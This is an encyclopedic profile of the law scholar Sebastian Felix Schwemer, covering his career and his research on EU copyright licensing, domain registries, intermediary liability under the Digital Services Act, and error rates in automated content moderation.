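# Sebastian Felix Schwemer: career and work in copyright, platform and AI law

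## Who is Sebastian Felix Schwemer, and what posts has he held?

Sebastian Felix Schwemer is a legal scholar who works on internet copyright, the regulation of companies that carry and host other people's content, and artificial intelligence law. Since 2025 he has been Professor of Law and Technology at BI Norwegian Business School in Oslo, where he belongs to the Department of Law and Governance and co-directs the Nordic Centre for Internet and Society. He is on leave from an associate professorship at the University of Copenhagen, where he took his doctorate in 2016 and spent most of his career before moving to Norway.

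His University of Copenhagen staff page, *Sebastian Felix Schwemer*, describes his field as "Regulation of & by technology". Regulation of technology covers the rules that legislators make for platforms or AI. Regulation *by* technology means software that itself applies rules to people, such as a filter that blocks an upload because it matches a copyrighted song, or a program that helps an official decide a case. Much of his writing combines the two, asking what the law should require of those who hand enforcement or decisions to machines.

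### Education and first research

Schwemer first studied German law at Ludwig-Maximilians University in Munich, where he specialised in competition, intellectual property and media law and received the Diplom-Jurist, a university law degree, in 2010. In 2012 he completed a Master of Science in law, economics and management at the University of Copenhagen and Copenhagen Business School. The dates come from his current staff profile at BI Norwegian Business School, *Sebastian Felix Schwemer*, and the subjects from an old University of Copenhagen profile. The old profile also lists the London School of Economics and the University of Verona beside the German degree, and McGill University in Canada beside the Danish one, presumably for terms abroad.

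The earliest article on his publication list, from 2012, deals with the legal protection of food by place of origin. In 2013 he began doctoral research at Copenhagen on the licensing of music and film for online streaming in Europe, and he received his PhD in 2016. In 2015 he was also a fellow at the Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) in Berlin, in a group on "Global Constitutionalism and the Internet". HIIG's profile of him from that period, *Sebastian Felix Schwemer*, mentions an interest in automating legal work with machine learning, which predates his published research on AI in legal decisions. He taught a Copenhagen course on law, science and technology in the autumn of 2014, and in 2017 he lectured on the legal aspects of AI at a Danish IT law conference.

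He worked for law firms and technology start-ups before and during these years. He co-founded the #CPHFTW foundation, which serves Copenhagen's start-up community, and Techfestival, a technology festival there.

### Copenhagen and Oslo, 2017 to 2024

From 2017 to 2019 Schwemer was a postdoctoral fellow shared between the University of Copenhagen and the Danish Internet Forum (DIFO), which is responsible for the .dk domain. DIFO and Innovation Fund Denmark, a state research funder, paid for the project. He studied what role domain registries, which run top-level domains such as .dk, should play when websites carry unlawful content. DIFO had an obvious stake in that question, which is worth remembering when reading the resulting work.

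In November 2018 he received the Tietgen Prize for his doctoral research. The Danish Society for Education and Business gives the prize to younger researchers in the social sciences and humanities whose work bears on business. According to DIFO, Schwemer shared the DKK 500,000 prize with the economist Mette Trier Damgaard of Aarhus University. Peter Møllgaard, who chaired the award committee, praised Schwemer's research and his activity outside the university.

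Schwemer became an associate professor at Copenhagen's Centre for Information and Innovation Law (CIIR) in 2020 and directed the centre from 2022 to 2024. The Faculty of Law set up CIIR in January 2010 from a research team formed the year before. Its staff work on intellectual property, data protection, and internet and technology regulation, and CIIR's *About the centre* describes the research as legal at its core but open to methods from other disciplines. Several professors in this small group, including Thomas Riis, Jens Schovsbo and Henrik Udsen, have written with Schwemer repeatedly, and in 2019 they and others produced a Danish textbook on information law.

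Alongside his Copenhagen posts, Schwemer held positions at the University of Oslo. He was a guest researcher at the Norwegian Research Center for Computers and Law (NRCCL) in 2018 and 2019, and an adjunct associate professor there from 2020 to 2024. The university also listed him as an adjunct at its Centre on Experiential Legal Learning.

NRCCL is much older than CIIR. Schartum (2008), its chair at the time, traced it in *Norwegian Research Center for Computers and Law* to 1970, when the law professors Knut Selmer and Jon Bing began research on computers and law at Oslo. The subjects he listed include internet governance and media law, data protection and information security, electronic commerce, and the use of computing in government. The centre's work on the domain name system, which it studied as part of internet governance, and on legal technology, meaning software for legal work, is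 close to Schwemer's own interests. Bing wrote about "computer-friendly legislation" as early as 1977, and Schartum's 1993 doctoral thesis examined the program code of the Norwegian government's automated decision systems.

While at Copenhagen and Oslo, Schwemer also advised public bodies. In 2020 he worked for the European Commission on revising EU rules for internet intermediaries, according to ISLC's *Sebastian Schwemer*. He was a fellow at ISLC, a research centre at the University of Milan, from 2023 to 2025. He has taught much the same subjects he researches, including information law and IT law at Copenhagen, and platform governance and a course on legal technology and AI at Oslo. He teaches EU data law at BI.

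Several web pages about him are out of date and contradict one another. CIIR's *Contact us* page names him as head of the centre, but its staff list names Schovsbo. An earlier version of BI Norwegian Business School's *Sebastian Felix Schwemer* lists him as keeping a 10 per cent position in Copenhagen. According to the newest BI profile, which resolves both points, his directorship ended in 2024 and he is on leave from Copenhagen.

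### The move to BI and the current projects

Schwemer co-directs BI Norwegian Business School's Nordic Centre for Internet and Society (NCIS), which dates from 2016. Its stated purpose is to understand how new internet technologies affect working life and society. Much of its network comes from management, communication and organisation research, including people who study gig work or crowdfunding, so a lawyer there has rather different colleagues from those at CIIR. His current projects are large consortia in which legal scholars also work with computer scientists and social scientists. Most of these projects are at an early stage.

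REGULAIRE, short for Regulatory Learning for the Governance of Transformative Technologies, is a network that will train 15 doctoral candidates with funding from the European Union's Marie Skłodowska-Curie programme. Schwemer shares its scientific leadership as a co-principal investigator. The Technical University of Munich coordinates the network, and BI is one of the beneficiaries, although BI has announced that it "co-leads" the network. Schwemer's other employer, the University of Copenhagen, is also a partner. Lönnqvist (2026) reported in *MSCA Doctoral Network on Knowledge and Practices for AI Governance Awarded* that the EU approved 141 of the 1,616 applications in that funding round, just under 9 per cent. Lund University planned to recruit its candidate in the autumn of 2026.

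Legislatures that write rules for a fast-changing technology will get some of them wrong, and "regulatory learning", the network's subject, is how institutions discover and correct these mistakes. BI Norwegian Business School's *BI leads two doctoral networks on AI* (2026) divides the subject into how evidence moves between research and policy, how supervisory authorities build expertise, and how feedback from practice can improve oversight. The candidates will also study regulatory sandboxes, supervised settings where developers can test a product while the authority observes and learns. The network covers quantum technology and neurotechnology as well as AI.

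The Norwegian Centre for Trustworthy AI (TRUST) is one of six national AI centres that the Research Council of Norway chose from 50 applications, and it runs from 2025 to 2030. Each centre gets up to NOK 200 million over five years, according to Research Council of Norway's *The Norwegian government's billion-kroner investment*. TRUST aims to develop AI that people can understand and rely on, with trials in fields such as health care, transport and public administration. According to Norwegian Computing Center's *The Norwegian Centre for Trustworthy AI*, it has 80 partners, and law is one of its main disciplines, along with technology, social science and philosophy. Arnoldo Frigessi of the University of Oslo heads the centre, and BI is one of its research partners. BI gives Schwemer's role as "RA Co-PI", which seems to mean that he jointly leads one of the centre's research areas.

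Schwemer is a team member in the RAISE Monitoring Hub, a project planned to run for three years and funded by NordForsk, the research funding body of the Nordic Council of Ministers. NordForsk selected it as one of 17 projects from 200 applications. BI Norwegian Business School's *Christian Fieseler, Samson Esayas and Sebastian Schwemer join new NordForsk-funded AI initiative* names three members of the BI group: the communication scholar Christian Fieseler, who leads it, and the law professors Samson Esayas and Schwemer.

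The researchers want to map the AI systems that Nordic public authorities use and publish the results in an open database. A dashboard will show what citizens and experts in each country think of these systems. NordForsk's *Monitoring Hub for Mapping and Surveying Responsible Artificial Intelligence and Societal Engagement* justifies the project on the grounds that current rules focus on individual rights such as privacy and can miss harms to whole groups or to trust in institutions. The project's standard is "digital dignity", by which its planners mean fair representation, recognition and a say for the people affected. They are especially interested in how AI affects officials' discretion. A caseworker who asks an AI tool to interpret an eligibility rule or draft a letter still signs the decision, but the tool may have influenced it in a way that nobody can later see.

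BI also lists the project Truth, Information, Democracy and Law (TIDAL) among his activities but does not state his role. In Denmark, the Pioneer Centre for AI's page *Sebastian Schwemer* lists him in a programme on data quality for AI that runs from 2026 to 2028.

### The law behind his work

Most of Schwemer's research builds on a few concepts in EU law. The first is the intermediary, a company or body that carries, stores or gives access to other people's information online, such as a broadband provider, web host or video platform. If someone uploads a pirated film to a video platform, the film's owner can sue the uploader, but the uploader may be anonymous or unable to pay, while the platform is easy to find and has money. If the platform were liable for every unlawful upload, it would have to check everything in advance or stop accepting uploads.

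The usual legal solution is a liability exemption, or safe harbour, which frees an intermediary from liability for its users' unlawful content if the intermediary meets set conditions. The uploader remains liable. A court can still order the intermediary to end or prevent an infringement, so the exemption protects mainly against damages claims and punishment.

The e-Commerce Directive of 2000 first set these exemptions for the whole EU. It covers three activities: passing information along ("mere conduit"), keeping temporary copies to speed up transmission ("caching"), and storing information for users ("hosting"). Hosts must do the most to keep their exemption, because they have to act quickly once they know of illegal content. The directive also forbids member states from requiring intermediaries to monitor everything they carry or store.

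The Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU regulation of 2022, kept the exemptions largely unchanged and added duties on how intermediaries handle content and complaints. Hosts must give people a way to report illegal content and must tell users why they removed a post or restricted an account. All but the smallest online platforms must also run a complaints system. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce the wider risks their services create, such as risks to public debate.

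The AI Act, a 2024 regulation, sets duties for AI systems according to the risk of their use. It bans a few practices and reserves its strictest requirements, such as documentation, data quality and human oversight, for high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if its intended use is on the Act's list of sensitive uses or if it forms part of certain regulated products. The list includes software that helps judges research and interpret the law, but not filters that platforms use to find pirated music. The Act applies across sectors, and *The Bathtub of European AI Governance* (Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Act also provides for regulatory learning, so that the rules can keep up with the technology.

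## How did he move from copyright licensing to internet intermediaries?

In his doctoral research, Schwemer studied how online services get the right to offer music or film in more than one EU country. From about 2017 he worked more on unlicensed use, and on which companies should act when a website carries pirated or otherwise unlawful content.

### Licensing music and film across borders

Copyright in the EU is national, so the producer of a Danish film holds separate rights in Denmark, Germany and every other member state, and can sell each to a different company. If a streaming service buys the Danish rights and a broadcaster buys the exclusive German rights, the service has no right to show the film in Germany. A Danish subscriber visiting Berlin may then be unable to watch the film on the service's app.

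Schwemer's thesis, *Digital content licensing* (2016), examined how the EU had tried to loosen this system through legislation and competition law. Legislation sets rules in advance, while competition law lets the European Commission and the courts act against agreements that already restrict trade. He studied the use of both in the markets for music and for film and television, where the obstacles differ. He turned the thesis into a book, *Licensing and Access to Content in the European Union*, published by Cambridge University Press in 2019.

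Composers usually license their songs through a collective management organisation, or collecting society, which represents thousands of them and passes on the money. The societies long had contracts with one another under which the Danish society, for example, could license the German society's songs, but only for use in Denmark. A streaming service could therefore license most of the world's music from one society, but only for that society's country. Lecture slides by Schwemer (2021), *A Digital Single Market for creative works in the 21st century*, trace how this changed. The European Commission challenged the territorial limits in proceedings named after CISAC, the international confederation of these societies, which supplied the model contract. In a related case brought by the Swedish society STIM, the EU's General Court held that a national limit in every such contract was not objectively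 necessary.

The Commission had also recommended in 2005 that right holders should be free to choose one society to license their work throughout Europe. Large music publishers then moved their catalogues into separate licensing bodies. A music service could now license one publisher's songs for all of Europe, but it needed licences from many bodies to offer a full catalogue. Directive 2014/26/EU tried to reunite the catalogues. It requires a society that licenses online music across borders to show that it can process such licences properly, and in some circumstances to take on the catalogue of a society that cannot. Schwemer found the legislation and competition cases fairly consistent with each other, because both relied on societies competing for catalogues. He added that the directive favours an oligopoly, a market with a few large players.

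In film and television the obstacle is the exclusive national licence. The leading case concerned Karen Murphy, an English pub landlady who showed Premier League football with a Greek decoder card that cost less than a British subscription. In 2011 the Court of Justice of the EU accepted that a league may sell its rights country by country, but it objected to an additional clause in which broadcasters promised not to supply decoder cards to customers abroad. The Commission later investigated contracts between film studios and pay-TV companies, and Paramount offered to stop geo-blocking, the practice of refusing customers because of where they are. Schwemer saw the investigation as a test of how far the Murphy ruling applied beyond football and broadcasting. In December 2020 the Court of Justice annulled the decision that had made Paramount's promise binding, after the French broadcaster Canal+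 objected that the decision interfered with its own contract.

Legislators chose a narrower solution, the portability regulation, which since April 2018 has obliged paid streaming services to work for subscribers who are temporarily in another member state. Under a legal fiction, a Danish subscriber in Berlin is treated as if she were watching in Denmark, so the service needs no German licence. Free services may opt in. The regulation does not help someone who lives in Germany and wants to subscribe to the Danish service. The geo-blocking regulation of 2018 stops traders from treating customers in other member states worse without good reason, but its main rule on access to services exempts those that chiefly offer copyrighted works. In 2016, a European Parliament committee had proposed deleting this exemption. When the Commission reviewed the regulation in December 2020, it saw benefits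 in extending the rules to film but wanted further assessment first.

Schwemer concluded in the thesis that legislation and competition cases had softened the effects of territorial licensing, though not equally in the two markets. He also found that the two did not always fit together, and he called for more coherent measures. His sharper criticism was that the EU may have put competition first and harmonisation second, and given less attention to consumers and innovative services. The law on film supports this criticism fairly well. Danish subscribers gained a firm right to use their service while travelling, but a German who wants to pay for the same service still depends on what the right holder is willing to license.

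A bookseller's page for Schwemer's book quotes two favorable reviews. Hayleigh Bosher, on the intellectual property blog IPKat, recommended it to scholars, policymakers and practitioners, and mentioned its practical solutions. Morten Rosenmeier wrote in the Danish publication UfR Online that an accurate overview of the field had been very hard to get before, and praised the book's independent analysis. Booksellers choose flattering extracts, and Rosenmeier had written with Schwemer on Danish copyright law in 2018, so the quotes are weak evidence of how the field received the book.

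In 2026 Schwemer returned to the question of who pays for creative work in a Norwegian opinion piece written with Pierre Lison, a language technology researcher. Its title translates as "The idea of a content levy for AI is spreading", and BI Norwegian Business School lists it among Schwemer's media contributions. Under a levy, AI companies would pay a general charge for the creative work their systems are trained on, without negotiating over each item. The head of the French AI company Mistral has called for such a levy, according to ITPro's *Mistral CEO calls for AI cultural levy*. Members of the European Parliament have rejected a flat-rate payment in exchange for a global licence and prefer voluntary collective agreements for each creative sector, with a right for owners to keep their work out of AI training. Collecting societies, which take up much of Schwemer's thesis, would be obvious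 candidates to negotiate those agreements.

### What happens when a registry suspends a domain name

Schwemer's change of subject in 2017 was smaller than it looks, because private contracts regulate much of what happens in both fields. He also calls the collecting societies "intermediaries" on his licensing slides. His postdoctoral project with the Danish Internet Forum (DIFO) concerned a kind of company that was new to his work, the domain registry, which keeps the record of the names that people register under a top-level domain.

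A website sits on a computer with a numerical address. The domain name system (DNS) translates a name that people can remember into that number. If a registry suspends the name of a site that sells counterfeit shoes, the name no longer leads to the site. The site stays on its hosting company's server, and anyone who has the numerical address may still be able to reach it. Suspension also disables email and any other service that uses the name, everywhere in the world. A registry cannot remove only the unlawful pages of a site.

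In *The regulation of abusive activity and content*, Schwemer (2020) examined what registries' terms of service allow them to do with this power. He compared the terms of 30 European country-code registries as of June 2019, looking for clauses on how holders use domain names or on the content of the websites behind them. Eleven registries had such a clause. Seven of these clauses were broad, such as a ban on use for "any unlawful purpose", and the other four named only specific wrongs such as phishing or malware. The remaining 19 registries appeared to have no such clause, and some, including Austria's, stated that they act only on a ruling or an instruction from an authority.

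The 11 registries managed about 47 per cent of the 61.7 million domain names in the sample, largely because they included Britain's .uk, the Netherlands' .nl and the EU's .eu, which are all big. Germany's .de, the largest with 16.2 million names, was not among the 11. Its terms allow termination when the registration of the name itself is manifestly unlawful, regardless of how the holder uses it.

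The scope of the clauses is often unclear. "Use" of a domain name can mean the choice of the name, a technical operation, or everything on the website. Belgium's terms forbid using a name in violation of the law but give a discriminatory *name* as the example. The .eu terms ban use for unlawful purposes and let the registry revoke a name for breach of its rules, yet the registry told Schwemer by email that it never acts on the basis of content. Denmark's terms mentioned content "of a highly offensive nature" and the Dutch terms mentioned decency, so both registries may have left themselves room to act against lawful material. None of the 30 sets of terms explicitly mentioned copyright or trademark infringement on websites, although right holders had pressed for action against it. The terms averaged about 6,200 words, and a standard readability formula put them at the level of a university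 student, which Schwemer noted was about the same as his own article.

To clarify the vocabulary, he proposed separating abuse *of* the DNS from abuse *on* it. Using domain names to control a network of hijacked computers is abuse of the DNS, while selling counterfeit shoes on an otherwise ordinary website is abuse on it. His reasons were that technical abuse is close to a registry's job while website content is far from it, and that suspending a domain name can sometimes end technical abuse but only makes content harder to find. The distinction is useful, but phishing is hard to classify. A fake bank page is content, yet registries and security specialists usually class it as technical abuse.

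A registry's terms set out its powers but give much less evidence of how it uses them. Schwemer defended relying on the terms by arguing that a court would look at the contract and would not be bound by industry practice. Several registries told him that the clauses mattered little in practice, and the few figures he found support this. In 2018, the Dutch registry received 35 requests under its takedown procedure and disabled seven domain names. Schwemer left out the contracts of registrars, which matter because most people buy their domain names from these resellers. An earlier American study by Brenden Kuerbis and colleagues had found clauses allowing cancellation over content in 59 per cent of registrars' terms.

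Schwemer preferred a less direct method, checking who the customers are. He thought it raised far fewer problems for fundamental rights, because a registry that cancels a name over a false address does not have to judge any content. In 2017 the Danish registry, DK Hostmaster, began to require Danish customers to prove their identity with the national login system, and it assessed foreign customers by risk. By the registry's own figures, the share of online shops that it suspected of infringing intellectual property fell from 6.73 to 0.12 per cent. The figures compare only before and after, however, and the sellers may have moved to other domains. DK Hostmaster was also a subsidiary of DIFO, Schwemer's funder. He wrote that he had full academic freedom and acknowledged that the results might be in DIFO's interest.

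He expected registries to become more involved in policing content, and he warned against a "silent drift" in that direction. In October 2019 a group of registries and registrars, including Britain's registry, had declared that they should act even without a court order against child sexual abuse material, illegal opioid sales, human trafficking and credible incitement to violence. The group called suspending a domain name a blunt and disproportionate tool.

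### Trusted notifiers

A registry that does not want to judge websites can leave that to a trusted notifier. This is a third party to which an intermediary gives a privileged channel for reporting unlawful content, and whose reports it handles faster than those from the public. A trusted notifier may be a public body, such as a consumer protection agency, or a private one, such as an association of film companies.

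Schwemer (2019), in *Trusted notifiers and the privatization of online enforcement*, compared trusted notifier arrangements for online platforms and domain registries. Platforms that store users' posts already have to act on notices to keep their liability exemption, so a trusted notifier extends an existing procedure. EU law had no comparable procedure for registries, so the arrangement added a new, voluntary layer of enforcement, and the registry and the notifier largely wrote its rules themselves.

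Schwemer's main objection was procedural. A public authority that reports a site must follow administrative law, the constitution and human rights law. When a film association reports the same site and a private registry suspends the domain name, it is much less clear which safeguards apply to the person who loses it. The association also has an interest in the outcome. He found this especially worrying for domain names because a registry is so far removed from the content. He criticised how little outsiders knew about the existing arrangements and argued for more transparency and a minimum framework in legislation.

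There is a reasonable case for trusted notifiers. A specialist body probably sends better reports than an anonymous member of the public, and a small registry has no staff to assess counterfeit goods or extremist videos. The minimum framework Schwemer proposes would regulate these arrangements without banning them.

### Advice to the European Commission

In his work on registries, Schwemer repeatedly encountered a gap in the e-Commerce Directive, whose liability exemptions do not explicitly cover domain name services. In July 2020 he, Tobias Mahler and Håkon Styri delivered a study of this and several similar gaps to the European Commission, which was then preparing the Digital Services Act (DSA). The study, *Legal Analysis of the Intermediary Service Providers of Non-hosting Nature* (Schwemer, Mahler and Styri, 2021), covered intermediaries that do something other than store content for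 users. Mahler is a law scholar at the University of Oslo who has written a book on the regulation of top-level domains, and Styri worked for the Norwegian government.

Two of the directive's exemptions, "mere conduit" and "caching", concern such companies. The mere conduit exemption covers a company that transmits information or provides access to a network, as long as it does not start the transmission, choose the recipient, or select or change the information. To rely on the caching exemption, a company must leave the information unchanged and remove its copy once it learns that the original has been removed or that a court has ordered removal.

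Several services did not fit either description. The conference slides of Schwemer, Mahler and Styri (2020), *Reforming the liability of non-hosting intermediaries*, set out the difficulties one by one:

- **Domain name system.** A registry helps people find information but does not transmit it or provide access to a network. A Court of Justice ruling on a company that rented out numerical internet addresses did not settle the matter.
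- **Content delivery networks.** These companies keep copies of a website on servers near its visitors, so that pages load quickly. That resembles caching, but the networks combine it with functions that did not exist in 2000.
- **Cloud processing.** The directive's hosting exemption covers storage, and a cloud company may also run programs or convert files. If it converts a video to another format, it is debatable whether it has changed the information or only its presentation.

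Live-streaming was a further problem because the service transmits the video as it happens, so there may be no stored file to remove. The Court of Justice had already removed most of the doubt about public wi-fi in 2016, when it applied the mere conduit exemption to a shop owner with an open network.

Because of the gap for domain names, a registry, which never handles a pirated film, might have had weaker protection than the hosting company that stores it. Schwemer and colleagues proposed judging services by how close they are to the content and whether they have a proportionate way to act against it. By both criteria, a registry should be one of the last services asked to act.

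They nevertheless thought the exemptions had aged well, and recommended keeping the main approach and its conditions while clarifying the grey areas and closing the gaps. In 2021 the three published "Liability exemptions of non-hosting intermediaries: Sideshow in the Digital Services Act?" in the *Oslo Law Review*. The title's question was fair, because most of the political argument about the DSA concerned large platforms.

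### What the Digital Services Act did

The final DSA broadly matches the advice. Its Articles 4 and 5 keep the exemptions for mere conduit and caching with nearly the same conditions. The clarifications are in the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles. Recital 28 confirms that domain name services, registries, content delivery networks and cloud infrastructure can benefit from the exemptions. Recital 29 places registries under mere conduit, content delivery networks under caching and cloud computing under hosting. Neither recital mentions live-streaming.

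The recitals leave some doubt about whether domain name services are protected. Recitals help courts interpret a law but create no rules, and recital 28 protects the listed services only "to the extent that" they qualify under one of the three old definitions. The definition of mere conduit still refers to transmitting information or providing access to a network, and Schwemer and colleagues had pointed out that domain name services do neither. A court will probably follow the recitals and protect a registry, but the decision would be easier if legislators had added registries to the definition.

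The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2020), which accompanied the proposal for the DSA, lists the study among eight that the Commission had commissioned or supported. The bibliography also includes Schwemer's 2018 article on registries and his report on a workshop about the liability of DNS services. The assessment favoured keeping the existing liability regime "including some clarifications", much as the study had advised. Recital 28 of the DSA refers to "technical auxiliary functions", which is close to the study's term, "auxiliary network functions".

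That is suggestive, but it does not prove that the study changed the law. The European Parliament had called for clarification in 2017, and a Commission paper that leaked in 2019 said the rules for the DNS needed it, so the Commission had settled on the direction before it received the study. Schwemer and his co-authors most likely contributed to the details, such as which services to name and how to describe them.

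The DSA met some of Schwemer's earlier demands on the duties of registries. Article 14 requires all intermediaries, including registries, to explain in clear language any restrictions they place on users' content, and to apply them with regard for fundamental rights. Under Article 7, an intermediary does not lose its liability exemption merely because it looks for illegal content on its own initiative and in good faith. This answers a question on the 2020 slides about what happens when a non-hosting company starts to moderate, but it may encourage the drift he had warned about.

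The DSA also has rules for trusted notifiers, which it calls trusted flaggers. A national authority must approve them, and they must be independent of the platforms and publish yearly reports. But these rules cover only online platforms, and the duty to give users reasons for a decision covers only companies that host content. Neither applies to a private arrangement between a registry and a film association, the case that had worried Schwemer most.

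## What has he shown and argued about automated content moderation?

Domain registries seldom act against content, but large platforms do so constantly, mostly with software. In 2007 YouTube introduced Content ID, which compares uploads with digital fingerprints of protected songs and films. Schwemer has written about such enforcement since at least 2019, when he and Thomas Riis published "Leaving the European Safe Harbor, Sailing towards Algorithmic Content Regulation". Much of his later work shares the idea in that title, that a platform will turn to algorithms to protect itself if it loses its liability exemption.

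### Article 17 and Article 20

Article 17 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive removed the exemption for copyright only. It applies to platforms whose main purpose is to store and share large amounts of copyrighted work that users upload, and which organise and promote that work for profit. It covers YouTube, Facebook and Instagram but not Wikipedia or GitHub. It is unclear whether it covers many smaller services, because "main purpose" and "large amount" have no fixed meaning.

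A platform of this kind is directly liable if a user uploads a pirated film, unless it has made its best efforts to get a licence and to keep out particular works that right holders have told it about. To avoid liability, it must also remove a work quickly once it receives a notice, and try to stop anyone from uploading it again. A platform with millions of uploads can hardly do this without a filter.

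Article 17 also protects users by requiring that measures against piracy not block lawful uploads, including quotation, criticism, parody and pastiche. Fingerprint filters are poorly suited to this requirement because they can recognise a song but cannot tell whether the video around it is a parody. Poland asked the Court of Justice to annul the filtering provisions, arguing that they endangered free expression. The Court upheld them in April 2022, but ruled that letting users complain after removal does not protect them sufficiently. It also ruled that platforms cannot be required to block material if they would have to assess independently whether it is unlawful.

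Article 20 of the DSA requires online platforms to let users contest a removal free of charge for at least six months. Platforms may not leave decisions on these complaints to software alone, and appropriately qualified staff must supervise them. The initial decision to remove an upload can still be fully automated.

### Which DSA rules apply to copyright platforms?

Article 17 has its own, much vaguer provision on complaints, so it was unclear whether YouTube had to follow the DSA's detailed rules when it removed a video for copyright reasons. The European Commission told a working party of national governments that the DSA's rules on notices, complaints and out-of-court settlement would not apply to platforms covered by Article 17. Schwemer and João Pedro Quintais, a copyright scholar at the University of Amsterdam, disagreed in an article published in 2022, while the DSA was still a proposal.

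Both sides started from the principle that a special rule displaces a general one. Quintais and Schwemer argued that it does so only on the matters the special rule covers. They argued that the DSA therefore applies to copyright platforms on matters Article 17 does not cover, and also where the DSA has specific rules on a point that Article 17 leaves to the member states.

Article 17 does not cover recommendation systems or the wider risks that very large platforms must assess, so the DSA's rules on those subjects apply. The DSA's hosting exemption does not protect YouTube against copyright claims, because Article 17 expressly excludes it, but it still protects YouTube when a user uploads hate speech.

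Notices and complaints are a harder case. Article 17 requires only a "sufficiently substantiated" notice from the right holder, while the DSA lists what a notice must contain. Quintais and Schwemer acknowledged that the directive's vagueness could have been meant to leave room for national solutions, but pointed out that the Commission had already narrowed that room with long guidance on how to apply Article 17. They thought it made little sense for one platform to run different complaint procedures depending on whether it had removed a video for piracy or for hate speech. Better complaint procedures would also not weaken copyright, since a user complains only after the platform has taken the work down.

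They also wanted the DSA's rules against misuse to apply. These rules require platforms to suspend people who often send manifestly unfounded notices. Article 17 has no such sanction, although false copyright claims are a known problem.

Their reading is the better one on complaints, where Article 17 sets a goal and the DSA provides a suitable procedure for meeting it. But it remains a scholarly reading. Quintais, Katzenbach and colleagues repeated it in *Copyright Content Moderation in the European Union* (2024), after the DSA had become law, but acknowledged that the position was still uncertain and asked the Commission to clarify it.

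### The reCreating Europe project

That publication summarizes three years of work in reCreating Europe, an EU-funded project that started in January 2020. Schwemer, Quintais and Riis studied copyright moderation for the project with the communication researchers Christian Katzenbach and Daria Dergacheva of the University of Bremen, the copyright scholar Péter Mezei of the University of Szeged, and others.

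The group first compared ten national laws through desk research and two questionnaires to legal experts, one before and one after the deadline for putting the directive into national law. Some countries had copied Article 17 almost word for word and others had added to it. Some of the resulting laws were inconsistent with the Court's ruling in the Polish case.

The researchers also tracked changes in the terms and conditions of 15 platforms, from Facebook and YouTube to small networks such as Mastodon and specialised sites such as Twitch. Nearly all the platforms' terms had become more complex. YouTube's rules were spread across so many documents that the researchers could not reconstruct exactly how they had changed. Platforms had generally given themselves more power over copyright decisions, and large right holders seemed to benefit more than small ones. Facebook's Rights Manager, a tool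 for finding and controlling copies of one's own work, did not appear to be available to small creators.

Measuring the effects of moderation proved much harder. Gray and Suzor (2020) sampled 76.7 million YouTube videos and used YouTube's own data to see which ones later disappeared and why. YouTube then stopped supplying the reasons, so Schwemer, Katzenbach and colleagues had to report a cruder figure in *Impact of content moderation practices and technologies on access and diversity* (2023). They found that about 3.8 per cent of 91,000 videos were blocked or gone in the EU between 2019 and 2022. The earlier study had found that roughly 1 per cent were removed for copyright reasons.

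The researchers excluded videos whose disappearance they could explain in other ways, such as those from Russian channels that YouTube banned after the invasion of Ukraine. They could not establish why most of the rest had disappeared, so the findings do not show that copyright removals nearly quadrupled. Videos in categories such as film, music and gaming were more likely to be missing, which fits copyright enforcement but does not prove it.

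Schwemer and colleagues also compared the diversity of YouTube channels in four countries in 2019 and 2022, measuring it by the number of categories and how evenly channels were spread among them. Diversity fell in Estonia, Germany and France and rose slightly in Ireland. These changes did not match the dates or the content of the national laws on Article 17. They still wrote that their results "indicate a strong impact" of copyright regulation and moderation on diversity, but added that they could not fully verify this with the available data. The word "strong" is hard to justify from these figures. Dergacheva and Katzenbach published the YouTube study separately as *Mandate to overblock?* (2023).

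The interviews are small but more informative. The group spoke to 14 artists in several EU countries, nine of whom had had work taken down for copyright reasons or knew someone who had. The artists understood little of the rules and relied on stories from other artists. Most changed their work in advance or avoided posting some of it because they expected trouble from the platform, and removal statistics don't include work that was never posted.

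To address these problems, Quintais and colleagues recommended in the project that the Commission limit preventive filters to uploads that are identical or nearly identical to the work the right holder supplied. They also recommended that national laws treat parody and quotation as rights that users can enforce, and that trade secret protection not stop researchers from examining moderation algorithms. The group also identified a large gap in copyright law on demonetisation, where a platform leaves a video online but its maker loses the advertising income.

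Another recommendation was that people should check random samples of the filters' decisions. Riis had proposed this in a paper on "rough justice" for the project. He argued that platforms cannot give every user a full trial, and that the law should accept a cheaper procedure that is still much better than none.

Some data have since become available. In *Copyright Moderation on YouTube following the implementation of Article 17 CDSMD*, Dergacheva and Katzenbach (2024) found that YouTube had reported more than 946,000 moderation decisions on intellectual property to the DSA's public database by August 2024. The total doesn't show how many of those decisions were wrong.

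### When is a moderation decision correct?

Schwemer took up that question in *Decision Quality and Errors in Content Moderation* (2024), which grew out of the project. He defined a good decision as one that applies copyright law correctly, and assumed for this purpose that the law already strikes the right balance between owners and the public. On that assumption, removing too much content harms access to culture directly, while removing too little harms it in the long run by depriving creators of their due.

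A filter produces a *false positive* when it removes a lawful upload, such as a public-domain recording that it mistakes for a protected one. It produces a *false negative* when it fails to remove an unlawful upload, such as a pirated film.

He then examined how many errors EU law accepts, and found no consistent answer. Under the DSA's recitals, technology should be reliable enough to limit errors "to the maximum extent possible". The Act obliges intermediaries to publish indicators of their automated tools' accuracy and possible error rate, but does not distinguish between the two kinds of error. Article 17, read literally, is far stricter. Its application must "in no way affect legitimate uses", which would mean almost no false positives. In the Polish case, the Court's Advocate General, who gives an advisory opinion before the judges rule, thought a negligible number of false positives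 acceptable but would have forbidden filters that produce many. The judges did not adopt his remarks on error rates. Schwemer thought they had avoided the difficult middle ground, since recognising a quotation or parody often requires an independent assessment.

A low error rate can still mean many errors. In an invented example, users upload 1,000,000 items, 1 per cent of which are illegal, and a filter correctly judges 95 per cent of the legal items and 95 per cent of the illegal ones.

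| | Removed | Left online |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 illegal items | 9,500 | 500 |
| 990,000 lawful items | 49,500 | 940,500 |

If 1 per cent of items are illegal, a filter that correctly classifies 95 per cent of illegal items and 95 per cent of lawful ones is 95 per cent accurate, yet about 84 per cent of the items it removes are lawful. A filter that removed nothing would be 99 per cent accurate. For this reason, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024) argued in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* that platforms should report precision and recall. Precision is the share of removed items that were illegal, here 16 per cent, and recall is the share of illegal items that the filter found, here 95 per cent.

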